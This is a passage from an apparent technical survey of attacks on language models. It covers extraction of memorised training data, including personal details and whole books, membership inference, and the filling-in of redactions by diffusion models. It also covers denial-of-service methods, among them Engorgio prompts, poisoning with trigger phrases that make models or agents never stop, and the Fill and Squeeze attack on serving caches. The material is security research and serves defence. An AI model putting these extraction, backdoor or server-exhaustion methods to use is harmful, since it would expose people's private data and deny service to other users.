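*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-2 had memorised individual training examples. OpenAI had trained the model on 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, after removing duplicate documents. The model's average error on this text was only about 10% lower than on new text, and many people had taken such a small gap as a sign that a model had not memorised individual examples.

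The researchers had the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. They prompted a third of the samples with 5 to 10 tokens of text from the internet and used no prompt for the rest. For half of the unprompted samples, they added extra randomness at the start to make the text more varied.

Carlini and colleagues then had to find the memorised samples. High probability alone was a poor guide, because GPT-2 also gives a high probability to a phrase repeated many times. It was better evidence of memorisation if the full model gave a sample a much higher probability than a smaller version of GPT-2 did, or if the model predicted the text well but zlib, an ordinary compression program, could hardly shrink it. The researchers applied six measures to the three sets of samples and inspected 100 highly ranked samples for each of the 18 combinations. They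 searched for the text online, and OpenAI checked it against the training data.

Of these 1,800 candidates, 604 contained memorised text. The best combination, internet prompts ranked with zlib, found memorised text in 67 of 100 candidates, while ranking unprompted samples by probability alone found it in 9. Much of the text was harmless, such as news stories, error logs and software licences, but 16 samples gave a private individual's contact details. Another contained a random string of 87 characters that occurred in only one training document, where it appeared ten times.

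The figure of 604 is a very loose lower bound, since nobody inspected the other 598,200 samples. How much GPT-2 reproduced also depended heavily on the prompt. It continued π correctly for 25 digits when given only the first few digits, and for 799 digits when the prompt also included the number's name.

Researchers could test how much repetition memorisation needs because one page in the training data happened to list Reddit links, some of them many times. In 10,000 attempts, the largest model generated every link that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. A version with 345 million parameters generated about half of the links that the largest model did, and a version with 117 million generated none. The small gap in average error had been misleading because a few passages with very low error hardly change an average over 40 GB of text.

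### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured these effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 GB of text. Because they had the Pile, they could run the usual greedy-decoding test for extraction on about 500,000 passages, with prompts of different lengths and endings of 50 tokens. They chose the passages so that text with hundreds of copies in the Pile was as well represented as text with only a few.

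A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The share reproduced also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data. Models occasionally reproduced passages with few copies, so removing duplicates can reduce leakage but not eliminate it. Longer prompts also increased the share reproduced. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original text, and 65% when given 450.

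Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models reproduce more text only because they are better at guessing. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of what GPT-Neo reproduced was therefore memorised.

These percentages are high because the sample was full of repeated text. The largest model was estimated to have memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. An attacker would also rarely have 450 tokens of a document without having the rest of it. The effect of prompt length matters more to auditors, who will miss much of what a model has memorised if they test it with short prompts.

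### Books in open-weight models

An average over a whole training set is a poor guide to any one document in it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half of the books at random and picked the rest themselves, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta.

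They slid a 100-token window along the book in steps of ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they used the product formula to calculate the probability that the model would generate the last 50 tokens when given the first 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in the second half of at least one extracted passage.

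Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was trained on Books3 and memorised, on average, only about 0.6% of passages from the collection. But it memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of the first Harry Potter book was about 96%. The next table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, at stricter cut-offs than 0.1%.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more per try | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
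|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. As with *Sandman Slim*, most models had memorised little of most of the 200 books, so being in the training data is not enough for a book to be memorised. Model size does not explain all of the difference. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, a book from the random half of the sample, while two models of similar size from other companies covered 4% and 6%. Popular books probably also appear in the training data as quotations and excerpts from other websites. Even models that had memorised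 little of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* had memorised the same few famous passages.

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* also rose with prompt length, from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

The researchers checked that their method did not count lucky guesses. They ran it on books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage in the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. From a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could reproduce only widely quoted material, such as verses from the King James Bible.

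The coverage test supplies real text from the book at every step, so high coverage alone does not mean that someone could extract the whole book. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first Harry Potter book and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, a decoding method that follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, unrepresentative of most of the books they tested.

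An experiment like this cannot show what a guarded commercial service would release. The researchers chose the decoding method, faced no output filter or rate limit, and inserted the next chapter heading when the model's output was about to end at the close of a chapter. The model was a base version, which continues whatever text it is given, whereas a chatbot has had further training to answer users. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that existing attacks worked on open models but that ChatGPT required a new kind of attack.

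### How many bits a model can hold

A model can memorise only as much as its parameters can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting it only by memorising it.

Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. One such token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives the sequence a probability *p*, a compression program that uses the model needs only −log₂ *p* bits to store it. The saving is what the model has memorised:

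bits memorised = 704 − (−log₂ *p*).

Morris and colleagues added up the savings over all the sequences and repeated this with increasingly large datasets. The total rose at first, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits did not hold training data.

Other set-ups give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter in models that had seen each fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Capacity evidently depends on the type of data and the training, so 3.6 is only a rough guide. Morris and colleagues also measured it in models with at most 20 million parameters, far smaller than commercial ones.

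Even so, the limit helps show what a large model can and cannot have memorised. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 29 billion bits. If its training text has 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so the model cannot have memorised more than a small part of the text. But the capacity is not spread evenly across the text. A random ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits, the capacity of nine or ten parameters, so the model has room for millions of them.

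Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text with duplicates carefully removed. As the dataset grew, the models completed fewer of the training passages, until their success rate was almost the same as for passages they had never seen. They concluded that the remaining "extractions" were good guesses. They also argue that generating a text does not prove that a model memorised it, since a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

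Cooper and colleagues, in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, object that the supposedly unseen passages may have included near-copies of the training text. They also point out that a negative result for one extraction method is not evidence about another. The two groups do agree that an extraction rate means little unless it is compared with how often the model completes text it has not seen.

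### Comparing training text with unseen text

Cooper and colleagues make this check a formal part of the test. Their matched comparison has five steps:

1. Collect candidates, which are passages known or suspected to be in the training data.
2. Collect controls, passages of the same kind and length that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles from after its training ended.
3. Score all the passages in the same way, for instance by the probability that the model generates them after the text that precedes them.
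4. Choose an acceptable rate of false positives and use the controls' scores to set a threshold.
5. Claim memorisation only for candidates that score above the threshold.

With 5,000 controls and an acceptable rate of 1%, the threshold is the 50th-highest control score. If a candidate was not in the training data, its score is like another control score and is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 50 is 50/5,001, or just under 1%. A candidate below the threshold may still be memorised, since another prompt might make the model reproduce it.

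The third step matters because some methods can get a model to output almost anything. Earlier researchers had counted a famous remark by the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorised if they could find a prompt, shorter than the remark, that made the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues found such a prompt for Llama 2 13B, but they also found one for a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Success with this method is therefore not evidence that the model memorised the Gretzky remark, though it may well have.

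A more realistic experiment used OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters and a public training set. The candidates were 5,000 Wikipedia passages from 2021 to 2023, which the model had seen in training, and the controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024, which it had not. The model got 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 exactly by greedy decoding. It did so for 7.54% of the candidates and 1.84% of the controls. The control rate is the false-positive rate, so about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54) were false positives, though the comparison does not show which ones.

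When the model had to produce 50 tokens, it succeeded for only 0.74% of the candidates, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. The single control responsible for that rate turned out to have been in the training data. The longer test therefore gives much better evidence, and studies that count short matches without controls probably overstate memorisation.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes-or-no result. With exact probabilities as scores and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the comparison found memorisation in 2.64% of passages using 50-token endings and 1.06% using 10-token endings, after subtracting the false-positive rate from both figures.

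For books, Cooper and colleagues matched each title in Llama's training data with a newer book by the same author. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, was a 2025 novel from the same series. They removed passages in which the new book quoted older works, such as Poe's "The Raven", and set the threshold at the highest score among the remaining passages. This threshold is the maximum for one book and has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

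For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. These are probabilities for 50 tokens in a row, so they correspond to averages of about 0.29 and 0.38 per token. The model never gave 50 tokens of the author's new prose a probability above the threshold, so a higher probability for a passage from the old book is a sign of memorisation.

By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of the Coates essays. Only one passage from the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, passed the threshold.

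Much of this text would take far too many tries to sample. With a realistic limit of 100,000 tries per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7% if the copy may differ by up to five tokens. These limits apply to random sampling. Cooper and colleagues mention another decoding procedure that can extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples.

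The 68.5% figure for memorised text is therefore useful for understanding what the weights contain, while the smaller figures for extractable text are more relevant to an operator worried about what users can obtain.

### Membership inference on language models

Membership inference, the classic privacy attack on classifiers, has worked much less well on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) provided MIMIR, a set of tests that takes training records and unseen records from the same sources. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that attacks often barely beat guessing in controlled tests of this kind.

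Some earlier studies reported much better results, but they used recent text as the unseen records. An attack could then succeed by distinguishing newer text from older text, even if it could not detect membership in the training data.

The attacks might also have failed because they were weak. The strongest attacks compare the model with many reference models, some trained with the record and some without it, to tell whether a low error means that the model has seen the record or only that the text is easy to predict. Researchers had mostly avoided this method because training even one large language model is so expensive. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

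The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models that had seen each record once, with 20 training tokens per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

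A strong attack beats guessing, but not by much under ordinary training conditions, and few real attackers would have the resources to run it. Morris and colleagues derived a formula that uses the size of the dataset and the capacity of the model to predict the success of an attack that needs less computing power and uses only the model's error. It predicts that this attack does no better than chance on models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, which includes most current ones. They tested the formula on two models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It was accurate to within about 3 points where it predicted scores of 0.55 or 0.95, but up to 9 points too high where it predicted 0.75.

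An attacker can extract whole passages from a model and yet be unable to tell whether a given passage was in its training data. One reason for this apparent contradiction is that the AUC is an average over all records. If a model had memorised 1% of its training records so well that an attack always recognised them, and the attack could only guess about the rest, the AUC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely better than guessing. But if there were a billion records, ten million of them would be memorised, and an extraction attacker needs only some of those.

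Repeated text probably adds to the difference. If a passage occurs on a hundred web pages, leaving one page out of the training data hardly changes the model, so an attacker testing for that one record has little to detect. But the repetition also makes the passage easier to extract.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on an example and how extractable that example was. In their duplicate-free experiments, Morris and colleagues could extract nothing from some models on which membership inference scored as high as 0.97. A developer therefore cannot use a poor result for one attack as evidence that the other will fail.

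The matched comparison is a form of membership inference, but it leaves most records unclassified. On OLMo 2 32B, it flagged about 2.7% of the training passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Such an attack would be useful to someone who wanted to confidently identify a few training passages, even if its average score were close to chance.

### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far generate text from left to right, so researchers test them by giving them the beginning of a passage. A diffusion language model starts with text in which some or all tokens are blank and fills in the blanks over several steps, in any order. This changes how much training data the model reveals and how an attacker can prompt for it.

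*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* directly compares a diffusion model with a left-to-right model. The researchers trained both models, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same text, and then trained them further on emails from the energy company Enron. They gave the models the 100 tokens before an email address and counted the address as extractable if 10,000 tries had at least an even chance of producing it. Out of 3,000 cases, the address was extractable in 213 for the left-to-right model and 16 for the diffusion model.

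The diffusion model produced those 16 addresses only when it filled in one token per step, and it produced none when it filled in all the blanks at once. LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, went from 9 addresses to 179 with more steps. Each correct token makes the following ones more likely to be correct, but a model that fills in several blanks together cannot use one to help with the next. A provider that uses fewer steps to save time may therefore also reduce leakage.

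In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) argue that tests which supply only the beginning of a passage underestimate the risk of leakage. They further trained two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 text sequences, then gave the models 50 tokens out of 100. LLaDA reproduced the other 50 exactly in 0.18% of cases when it was given the first half, and in 0.41% when the given tokens were split between the beginning and the end.

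The risk is greater if an attacker has a redacted document, such as one a court has ordered a company to release with personal details blacked out. The attacker can replace the redactions with blanks and have the model fill them in. Wang and Asokan tested this attack with Enron emails and compared it with attacks on LLaMA-2-7B, a left-to-right model. In one of those attacks, they generated 16 guesses and chose the one that best fitted the text after the gap.

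| Model | Addresses recovered from the preceding text | Best of 16 guesses, using the text after the gap | Filling in the redaction directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (left to right) | 35.9% | 49.9% | not tested |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 16.3% | 23.4% | 40.5% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 2.9% | 4.7% | 10.8% |

Filling in the blanks raised leakage from the diffusion models by a factor of 2.5 to 4, but the left-to-right model still leaked the most under the best attack against it. Someone who sees an answer can also ask a diffusion model to fill in the question, a weakness that left-to-right models lack. After training on 10,000 prompt-response pairs, LLaDA reproduced the exact prompt from the response in 3.4% of cases and Dream in 1.8%.

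Before the extra training, LLaDA could fill in only 1.4% of the redacted email addresses, so most of those it recovered afterwards came from the Enron data. Wang and Asokan had to use added data because neither model's original training set is public. The models went through it five times, which encourages memorisation, so the percentages are more relevant to a company that adapts a model to its own documents than to leakage of web text from the original training. When they then trained LLaDA on general instructions, as a company might do before releasing it, the model leaked fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before.

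## Laboratory experiments on denial of service

Researchers who study denial of service measure time, electricity or the number of generated tokens. These depend on the machine as well as the model, so most of the experiments ran on hardware that the researchers owned or rented, where they could monitor the processors without slowing anyone else's service.

### Sponge examples

The idea of attacking a model through its workload predates chatbots. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. They kept the number of characters fixed, so an attack sentence was no longer than the ordinary sentences they compared it with.

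Two sentences of equal length can need very different amounts of work. A common word takes one token, while an unfamiliar one breaks into several. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens, or 7 with a single typing error. A long translation also takes more decode steps than a short one. Many of the numbers inside a network are zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces this saving, although Gu and colleagues note that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip these multiplications.

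Shumailov and colleagues found their sentences with a genetic algorithm. They started with 1,000 random sentences and kept the 10% that required the most processing. They then joined the beginning of one of these sentences to the end of another, changed some words at random and repeated these steps. To compare sentences, they estimated the number of operations when they had access to the model, and could use measured time or energy when they didn't.

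The attack targeted RoBERTa, a language model that classifies text, and several translation models. The table compares attack inputs with ordinary text of the same length, both run on a graphics processor.

| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Delay, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, judging grammar | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| RoBERTa, resolving pronouns | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
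| English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

The often-quoted factor of 30 is the top of a wide range. Random characters raised energy use considerably on some tasks, so an attacker could do some damage without searching for more effective inputs. The effect on image models was smaller. Sponge examples also lost most of their effect on models they were not made for. Sentences that raised one translation model's energy use by a factor of 41 raised that of three others by factors of only 1.8 to 2.8.

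An attacker can also build the extra energy use into the model during training. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) tampered with a few training updates so that the finished model used more energy on every input. This could happen if a company outsourced training to someone untrustworthy.

### Prompts that delay the end of an answer

Modern chatbots cope better with misspellings, and random sampling makes their answers vary. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, therefore attacked the end-of-sequence token directly. Their method, Engorgio, looks for a prompt that minimises

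Σᵢ P(end-of-sequence token at position *i*) + λ × (misfit).

The sum covers every position because nobody knows beforehand where the model would stop. The misfit term is large when the model assigns the sequence of tokens a low probability. Keeping the term small makes the model more likely to produce the long output that the attacker has planned, and λ sets the term's weight.

A prompt consists of whole tokens, which cannot be adjusted gradually, so Dong and colleagues gave each position in the prompt a probability for every possible token. They adjusted these probabilities for up to 300 rounds, then picked the most likely token for each position. This method requires access to the model's parameters, so the main experiments used 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The resulting prompts were usually 32 tokens long.

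The next table gives results for four of the models. The lengths are averages and include the prompt. The two LLaMA models are base models, while Samantha and Vicuna are chat models.

| Model | Length limit | Ordinary prompts | Sponge examples | Engorgio | Engorgio runs reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 2,048 | 622 | 1,278 | 2,019 | 95% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1,024 | 819 | 901 | 1,024 | 100% |
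| Samantha 7B | 4,096 | 314 | 285 | 3,952 | 95% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1,024 | 313 | 600 | 789 | 60% |

The limit on output length largely determines how large the attack's effect appears. LLaMA 2's text became only 1.25 times as long because its responses to ordinary prompts were already close to the limit. Samantha's text became 12.6 times as long with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but only about 4 times as long with a limit of 1,024.

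Randomness weakened the attack. At a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its most probable token, 98% of runs on StableLM reached the limit. At 0.7, only 33% did, and the model sometimes replied briefly that it did not understand. Adding an ordinary request for a long answer before the Engorgio prompt raised the share to 83%, compared with 4% for the request alone.

Dong and colleagues also rented a server from the hosting company Hugging Face, ran StableLM on it and had simulated users send requests. One attacker among ten users, or five among a hundred, was enough to delay the others considerably and almost stop the server's output. Ordinary requests waited much longer in the queue, although the model processed each one as quickly as before.

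### A benchmark for over-long answers

An attacker without access to the model's parameters can still search by trial and error for prompts that produce long answers. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods. EOGen evolves prompts of three to seven English words, much as the sponge search evolved sentences. RL-GOAL trains a small network to write prompts, rewarding it when the target model produces a long answer.

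Their main measure is the over-generation factor,

OGF = generated tokens / size of the context window,

where the context window is the amount of text the model is designed to handle at once. They also counted stalls, runs that reached the token limit without an end-of-sequence token. The limit was usually four times the context window, so the highest possible OGF was 4.

EOGen worked well on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, where its average OGF was 1.39, compared with 0.27 for ordinary instructions and 0.96 for prompts that explicitly asked the model never to stop. On the other two models, it performed about as well as random short prompts. It averaged 0.47 on LLaMA 2 7B, compared with 0.42 for the random prompts, and 0.49 on DeepSeek-Coder, compared with 0.50.

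RL-GOAL had a clearer effect. The comparison here is with the same models given no attack prefix, over 1,000 runs each.

| Model | Average tokens, no attack | Average tokens, RL-GOAL | OGF, RL-GOAL | Stalls, RL-GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 2.04 | 28.7% |
| LLaMA 2 13B Chat | 369 | 2,055 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 2.70 | 46.0% |

Manu and colleagues describe the 13B chat model as comparatively robust because it never stalled. Its answers still became 5.6 times as long, the same increase as for the 7B model, but its ordinary answers were much shorter.

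The OGF is a poor measure of the harm to a provider. A service that stops at the context window can never score above 1, however much its answers cost the provider. A 30,000-token answer from a model with a million-token window would score only 0.03. The amplification factor is more useful for this purpose.

### Training a model not to stop

Asking a model for an extremely long answer often fails to produce one. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave seven models 125 instructions to repeat a word, count, or write an article or program of up to 16,000 units. Every model's answers averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that models rarely write answers longer than the longest one used in their fine-tuning, the additional training on example conversations that turns a base model into an assistant.

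To test this, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nine ordinary examples and one containing a long repetition. When that repetition was longer, the model later gave longer answers to repetition requests, but its answers to other kinds of request did not change.

The researchers then made the single poisoned example as long as the model's maximum output. The attack cost less than a dollar through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Averaged over GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, answers to repetition requests grew from 537 tokens to the limit of 16,384, about 31 times as long. The models still repeated the word the user named, but not the requested number of times. A single poisoned example of a long article or program did not have this effect.

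Someone who publishes a model has more control. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and altered 1% of the training examples by adding a short trigger phrase and removing the end-of-sequence token. On LLaMA 2 7B, removing the token made almost no difference by itself, and answers to prompts containing the trigger averaged 135 tokens. Also replacing the training responses with short repetitive text raised the average to about 4,500 tokens.

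The most effective version changed the quantity that training minimises. For the poisoned examples, Gao and colleagues used

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average log P(end-of-sequence token),

so training pushed the probability of stopping towards zero at every position. Engorgio lowers the same probability by changing the prompt, whereas this attack changes the weights. With the trigger, LLaMA 2 7B now always ran to 16,384 tokens. Without it, the average answer had 133 tokens, compared with 129 for a model without poisoned examples.

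Gao and colleagues also poisoned agents, which are models that operate other software. When the trigger appeared, a programming agent wrote a program that never finishes, and an agent controlling a computer issued a command to wait for almost 28 hours. A shopping agent kept clicking a purchase button that the attacker had disabled. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases. A cap on generated tokens would not stop the first two attacks, because the program and the command are only a few tokens long. The operator would also need a time limit on the software the agent uses.

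### How continuous batching shares a processor

A long answer affects other users only through the resources they share with it. In static batching, an older method, the server starts a group of requests together and accepts no more until all of them have finished. If 15 requests in a batch of 16 need 200 tokens each and an attacker's request needs 8,000, then after 200 steps 15 places are empty for the remaining 7,800 while queued requests wait.

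Continuous batching fills those places again. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, describe how vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, does this:

1. New requests join a waiting queue in order of arrival.
2. The scheduler admits the request at the front if the KV cache has room for it.
3. Each decode step adds one token to every running answer.
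4. A finished request leaves at once and frees its memory, and the scheduler admits the next one.
5. If the running requests need more memory than is left, the scheduler interrupts the one it admitted most recently and puts it back at the front of the queue.

In the example, the 15 free places could serve another 585 short requests while the attacker's answer is still running (15 × 7,800/200). The attacker occupies one place and mostly delays their own answer.

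The users still affect one another. At each step, the processor reads the cached keys and values of all running requests, so one very long conversation slightly slows every answer in the batch. A full cache causes much longer delays, because the request at the front of the queue cannot start and vLLM does not skip it to start a smaller one that would fit. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. Each interruption also slows the server, because it has to recompute the lost part of the cache.

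### The dispute over long answers

Wang and colleagues argue that continuous batching makes attacks that provoke long answers largely ineffective. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on one graphics processor with up to 16 requests at a time. Even when 50% to 75% of requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself, ordinary users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token and about 7% longer between later tokens.

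They also derive a limit on the delay. If the cache has room and the server is not close to full capacity, one malicious request adds at most

(prefill time of the malicious request) / (places in the batch)

to another user's average wait for the first token. With a prefill time of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, that is about 6 milliseconds, however long the malicious answer becomes. But an attacker can try to break both conditions, by filling the cache or by overloading the server.

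Wang and colleagues tested an attack they named Fill and Squeeze. The attacker first sends requests that produce long answers to fill the server's cache, then shorter ones that keep it just over the limit, so that the scheduler repeatedly interrupts and restarts requests. The attacker cannot see the cache but can tell that it is filling because the gaps between tokens in their own answers lengthen. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the full attack raised the average wait for the first token to 12.1 seconds. The long requests alone raised it to 3.6 seconds, and the short ones alone had no effect.

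The next table gives ordinary users' average wait for the first token, in seconds. ExtendAttack gives the model long, trivial decoding tasks. SGLang is another open-source serving program.

| Serving program | Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| vLLM | Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
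| vLLM | DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |
| SGLang | Qwen3-8B | not given | 12.65 | 6.74 | 42.40 |
| SGLang | Gemma 3 12B | not given | 267.30 | 174.79 | 212.44 |
| SGLang | DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | not given | 1.97 | 57.53 | 55.07 |

These results do not support the claim that attacks based on long answers are largely ineffective. On vLLM, ExtendAttack made users of the DeepSeek model wait more than 160 times as long as usual, which was longer than Fill and Squeeze made them wait. LoopLLM, which had seemed harmless in the smaller experiment, made users of Qwen3-8B wait 12 times as long as usual. The scheduler interrupted requests 1,104 times during that run, so the cache must have been full. In the smaller experiment, with only 16 requests at a time, the cache probably still had room.

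SGLang was often more vulnerable. Before admitting a request, it reserves space for up to 4,096 tokens of future output, so a few dozen requests can use up its budget while much of the memory is still empty. Continuous batching protects other users while there is room for their requests, but long answers can take up that room.

Engorgio had no effect on the wait for the first token on vLLM, although Dong and colleagues had nearly stopped a rented server with it. This is weak evidence that batching protects servers, because the prompts probably did not produce long answers on Qwen3-8B. The 4,613 Engorgio requests to that model cost $1.18 in total, which pays for at most about 170 output tokens per request at the example prices that Wang and colleagues quote. Dong and colleagues also do not say how their server formed its batches.

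Averages also don't show how unevenly the delay falls. During Fill and Squeeze on Qwen3-8B, the average wait was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of ordinary requests waited about 400 seconds or longer. The whole attack used 180 requests and cost 75 cents. LoopLLM cost about the same, at 80 cents, but did much less damage on this model.

### Correct answers that arrive too late

Researchers measure the success of evasion attacks by counting wrong answers, but a denial-of-service attack can succeed even when every answer is correct. Fill and Squeeze delays users who send ordinary prompts to an unaltered model, so the attack does not make their answers worse. Gu and colleagues point out that a monitor that checks only the quality of answers may therefore miss such an attack.

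Poisoned models score about as well as clean ones on quality tests. GPT-4o scored 9.4 out of 10 on a standard set of instructions both with and without the poisoned example. The larger of the two programming agents solved 21.3% of one set of problems after poisoning, and a clean version solved 21.6%. Measuring answer length on ordinary prompts would not have exposed the poisoned LLaMA model either, because its answers were only four tokens longer than the clean model's. To detect the poisoning, a tester would have to happen upon the trigger, or the operator would have to notice during use that some answers always reach the length limit.

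Some attacks, such as Engorgio, are easier to spot. Engorgio prompts are strings of unrelated tokens, and anyone reading the extremely long answers would see that something was wrong. Automated accuracy tests would still miss the attack because those tests contain only ordinary questions.

Evasion results also carry over from the laboratory more easily than denial-of-service results. An altered image that fools a classifier should fool every copy of it, however many processors the copy runs on, but the delay caused by a denial-of-service attack depends on the server. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight graphics processors instead of two, an attack of the same strength no longer worked.

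### What a single server leaves out

None of these experiments tested autoscaling, which large providers can use to start more copies of a model when demand rises. The eight-processor result suggests that extra capacity would help, but Wang and colleagues had that capacity running before the attack began. A provider that adds machines during an attack has to add them faster than the queue grows, and pay for them.

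The experiments also left out most account controls. Shumailov and colleagues assumed that the attacker could send unlimited queries. Manu and colleagues did not test rate limits or filters, and all their models had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues assumed that the server did not limit how much of the cache one customer could fill, and that an attacker could evade per-account limits by opening several accounts. They accept that a strict limit enforced across all of a customer's accounts would weaken the attack.

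Most of the tests on vLLM used fairly uniform simulated users, who sent short instructions at random intervals. With longer conversations, Fill and Squeeze multiplied the wait for the first token on Qwen3-8B by 41 instead of 76. Wang and colleagues also replayed request patterns from a large record of real traffic and found that the attack cost up to 40% less at busy times, because ordinary users had already filled part of the cache. A replay fixes the arrival times, so it cannot show what happens when users give up or resend their requests.

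The researchers took one measurement on a working commercial system, a much larger Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but did not attack it. They tested whether an outsider could still estimate how full the cache was from the timing of tokens. The estimates were right 87% of the time in the laboratory and 77% on one copy of the commercial system. Accuracy fell to 68% when a router alternated requests between two copies. A large service may have many more copies, and an attacker who fills one copy's cache delays only the users whose requests go to that copy.

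## Tests against commercial AI services

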